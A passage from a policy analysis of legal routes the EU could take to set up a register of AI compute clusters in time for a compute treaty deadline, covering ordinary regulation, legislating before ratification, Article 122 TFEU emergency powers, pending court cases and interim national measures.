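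Parliament and the Council can work faster in a crisis. After Russia invaded Ukraine, they passed a law by the end of June 2022 requiring member states to fill their gas stores, as Diritti Comparati recounts. A cluster regulation passed as quickly would leave 20 days for companies to file their declarations and authorities to check them. The gas law also dealt with storage sites that governments already knew about, whereas a cluster law would have to reach owners nobody had listed.

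A directive would almost certainly be too slow. The NIS2 Directive took two years to pass. Member states then had 21 months to write it into national law, and most missed the deadline.

Separate national laws could be faster in some countries, but the slowest would hold up a complete European register. Suppose each of the 27 states had a 90% chance of meeting the deadline, independently of the others:

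0.9²⁷ ≈ 0.06

All 27 would be on time in only about 6% of cases. Each state would need about a 97.5% chance of being on time for the whole group to have an even chance. Both figures are illustrative because they treat the states' chances as independent. In reality, governments would copy one another's laws and face the same diplomatic pressure.

### Legislating before ratification

The Union can avoid most of the time pressure by passing its law before it ratifies the treaty, as it did with the Minamata Convention. It signed the convention in October 2013, adopted its mercury regulation on 17 May 2017 and ratified the convention the next day. With a compute treaty, the Commission could propose a regulation once negotiators had settled the text, and the Council could wait to conclude the treaty until the regulation was ready.

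However, the United States and China might not wait, and European companies would press their governments to join quickly to keep access to AI chips. The Union would also be legislating while the final thresholds might still change. The case for Article 114 would be weaker because no treaty would yet have made differing national laws likely. Some governments would object to losing treaty-making power to a law meant only as preparation.

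A law that applies only once the treaty binds the Union would partly address this, because companies would not have to declare anything if the treaty failed. The Union's unitary patent regulation has a similar condition. Parliament and the Council adopted it in December 2012, but it could not apply until an agreement creating a patent court entered into force in June 2023. A cluster law that waited ten years would be out of date, so it should include a review date and an easy way to update the technical definitions.

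Advance notice would also give owners time to hide or divide their clusters. An early count date would help against division, but authorities would need sales records from before that date to prove what an owner had held.

### Emergency legislation under Article 122

Article 122(1) of the TFEU lets the Council adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation" on a proposal from the Commission, without Parliament. The Council decides by qualified majority, so one reluctant government could not block the measure. The two energy laws in the table each took just over three weeks at most, well within the treaty's deadline.

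Supporters would have to show that a safety register responds to an economic problem. Their best argument would rest on the draft's sanctions. If missing a deadline could cut Europe off from AI chips, the Council could cite the article's example of severe difficulties in the supply of certain products. But the Union would have accepted the deadline when it joined and would have had months or years to prepare, so it could hardly call its own delay an emergency.

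Lawyers disagree about how broadly Article 122 TFEU applies, as Mańko (2025) describes in *Legal bases in Article 122 TFEU*. The Council's legal service holds that measures must be economic and temporary, and that the Council may not use the article to avoid normal procedures. The head of the Commission's legal service, writing privately, would also include non-economic measures with significant economic consequences. A study for Parliament points out that the wording of Article 122(1) does not require a crisis.

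The Council has also used the article for permanent laws that it activates only in an emergency. One such law, from 2022, secures the supply of medical products in a health crisis and allows the Commission to collect information on manufacturers' capacity and stocks. A temporary inventory of AI chips would be similar. But Kurcz, an official at the Commission's health emergency authority, explains that saving lives alone does not justify a measure under the article. Preventing an AI catastrophe would probably not be enough either, unless the Council could also show an economic need.

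The Court of Justice may soon clarify the limits of Article 122. Parliament has challenged SAFE, a programme of defence loans that the Council adopted under that article. According to the Council of the European Union's *Case before the Court of justice of the European Union* (2025), Parliament argues that SAFE is industrial policy and belongs under Article 173, and that the Council did not properly justify its use of Article 122. Verfassungsblog (2025) places SAFE in a trend, which began in the pandemic, towards using emergency powers without Parliament. The case was still pending in April 2026, when Finabel (2026) called it a test of the EU's "emergency constitution".

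Companies can challenge emergency laws too. Energy companies in Belgium challenged the windfall levy in court, and the Belgian Constitutional Court asked the Court of Justice whether Article 122(1) was a valid basis for it, according to the notice in Infor.pl's *Sprawa C-358/24* (2024). Cleary Gottlieb's *Article 122 TFEU as a Legal Basis for Energy Emergency Measures* notes that Hungary had recorded a reservation when the Council adopted the levy. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Hearings* (2026) lists the Belgian case for 9 June 2026, together with similar cases from Ireland and Italy. A cloud company required to declare its chips under an emergency law could bring the same kind of challenge.

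If the Court annulled such a law, it could keep the law's effects in place until the legislature replaced it. The European Parliament asked for this in the SAFE case, according to its *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)*. The damage would be harder to contain for a register, because the treaty body would already have passed the data to the US and Chinese governments. The Council could use Article 122 at most to cover a short gap before an ordinary regulation took effect, and even that would carry considerable legal risk.

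### Interim national measures

Member states could collect the first declarations themselves while the Union finished its regulation. Some governments can act quickly. The Italian government can issue a decree that takes effect at once, although it lapses unless parliament approves it within 60 days. In other countries, parliament would have to pass an ordinary act before the duty could bind companies.

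A government could also start by asking the largest cloud companies to report voluntarily. This would cover most of the chips but few of the small clusters, and an owner with something to hide would not answer, so the government could not promise the treaty body a complete register.

Interim laws would have the same gaps and duplicates as 27 permanent ones. The three-month standstill for new technical rules could also use up most of the 120 days. The notification rules exempt emergencies and some international agreements, but a government would have to show that an exemption applied. The emergency exemption requires unforeseeable circumstances, which would be hard to claim for a treaty deadline.

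Companies would also have to learn a national system and then switch to a European one. The Council could reduce this extra work by recommending that every government use the draft EU form, with the same chip conversion table and the same rule that owners declare chips where they are located. Each interim law should expire when the regulation starts to apply, and governments should transfer the data they have collected to the EU register so that the Dutch company does not have to declare its 20,000 H100-equivalents again.
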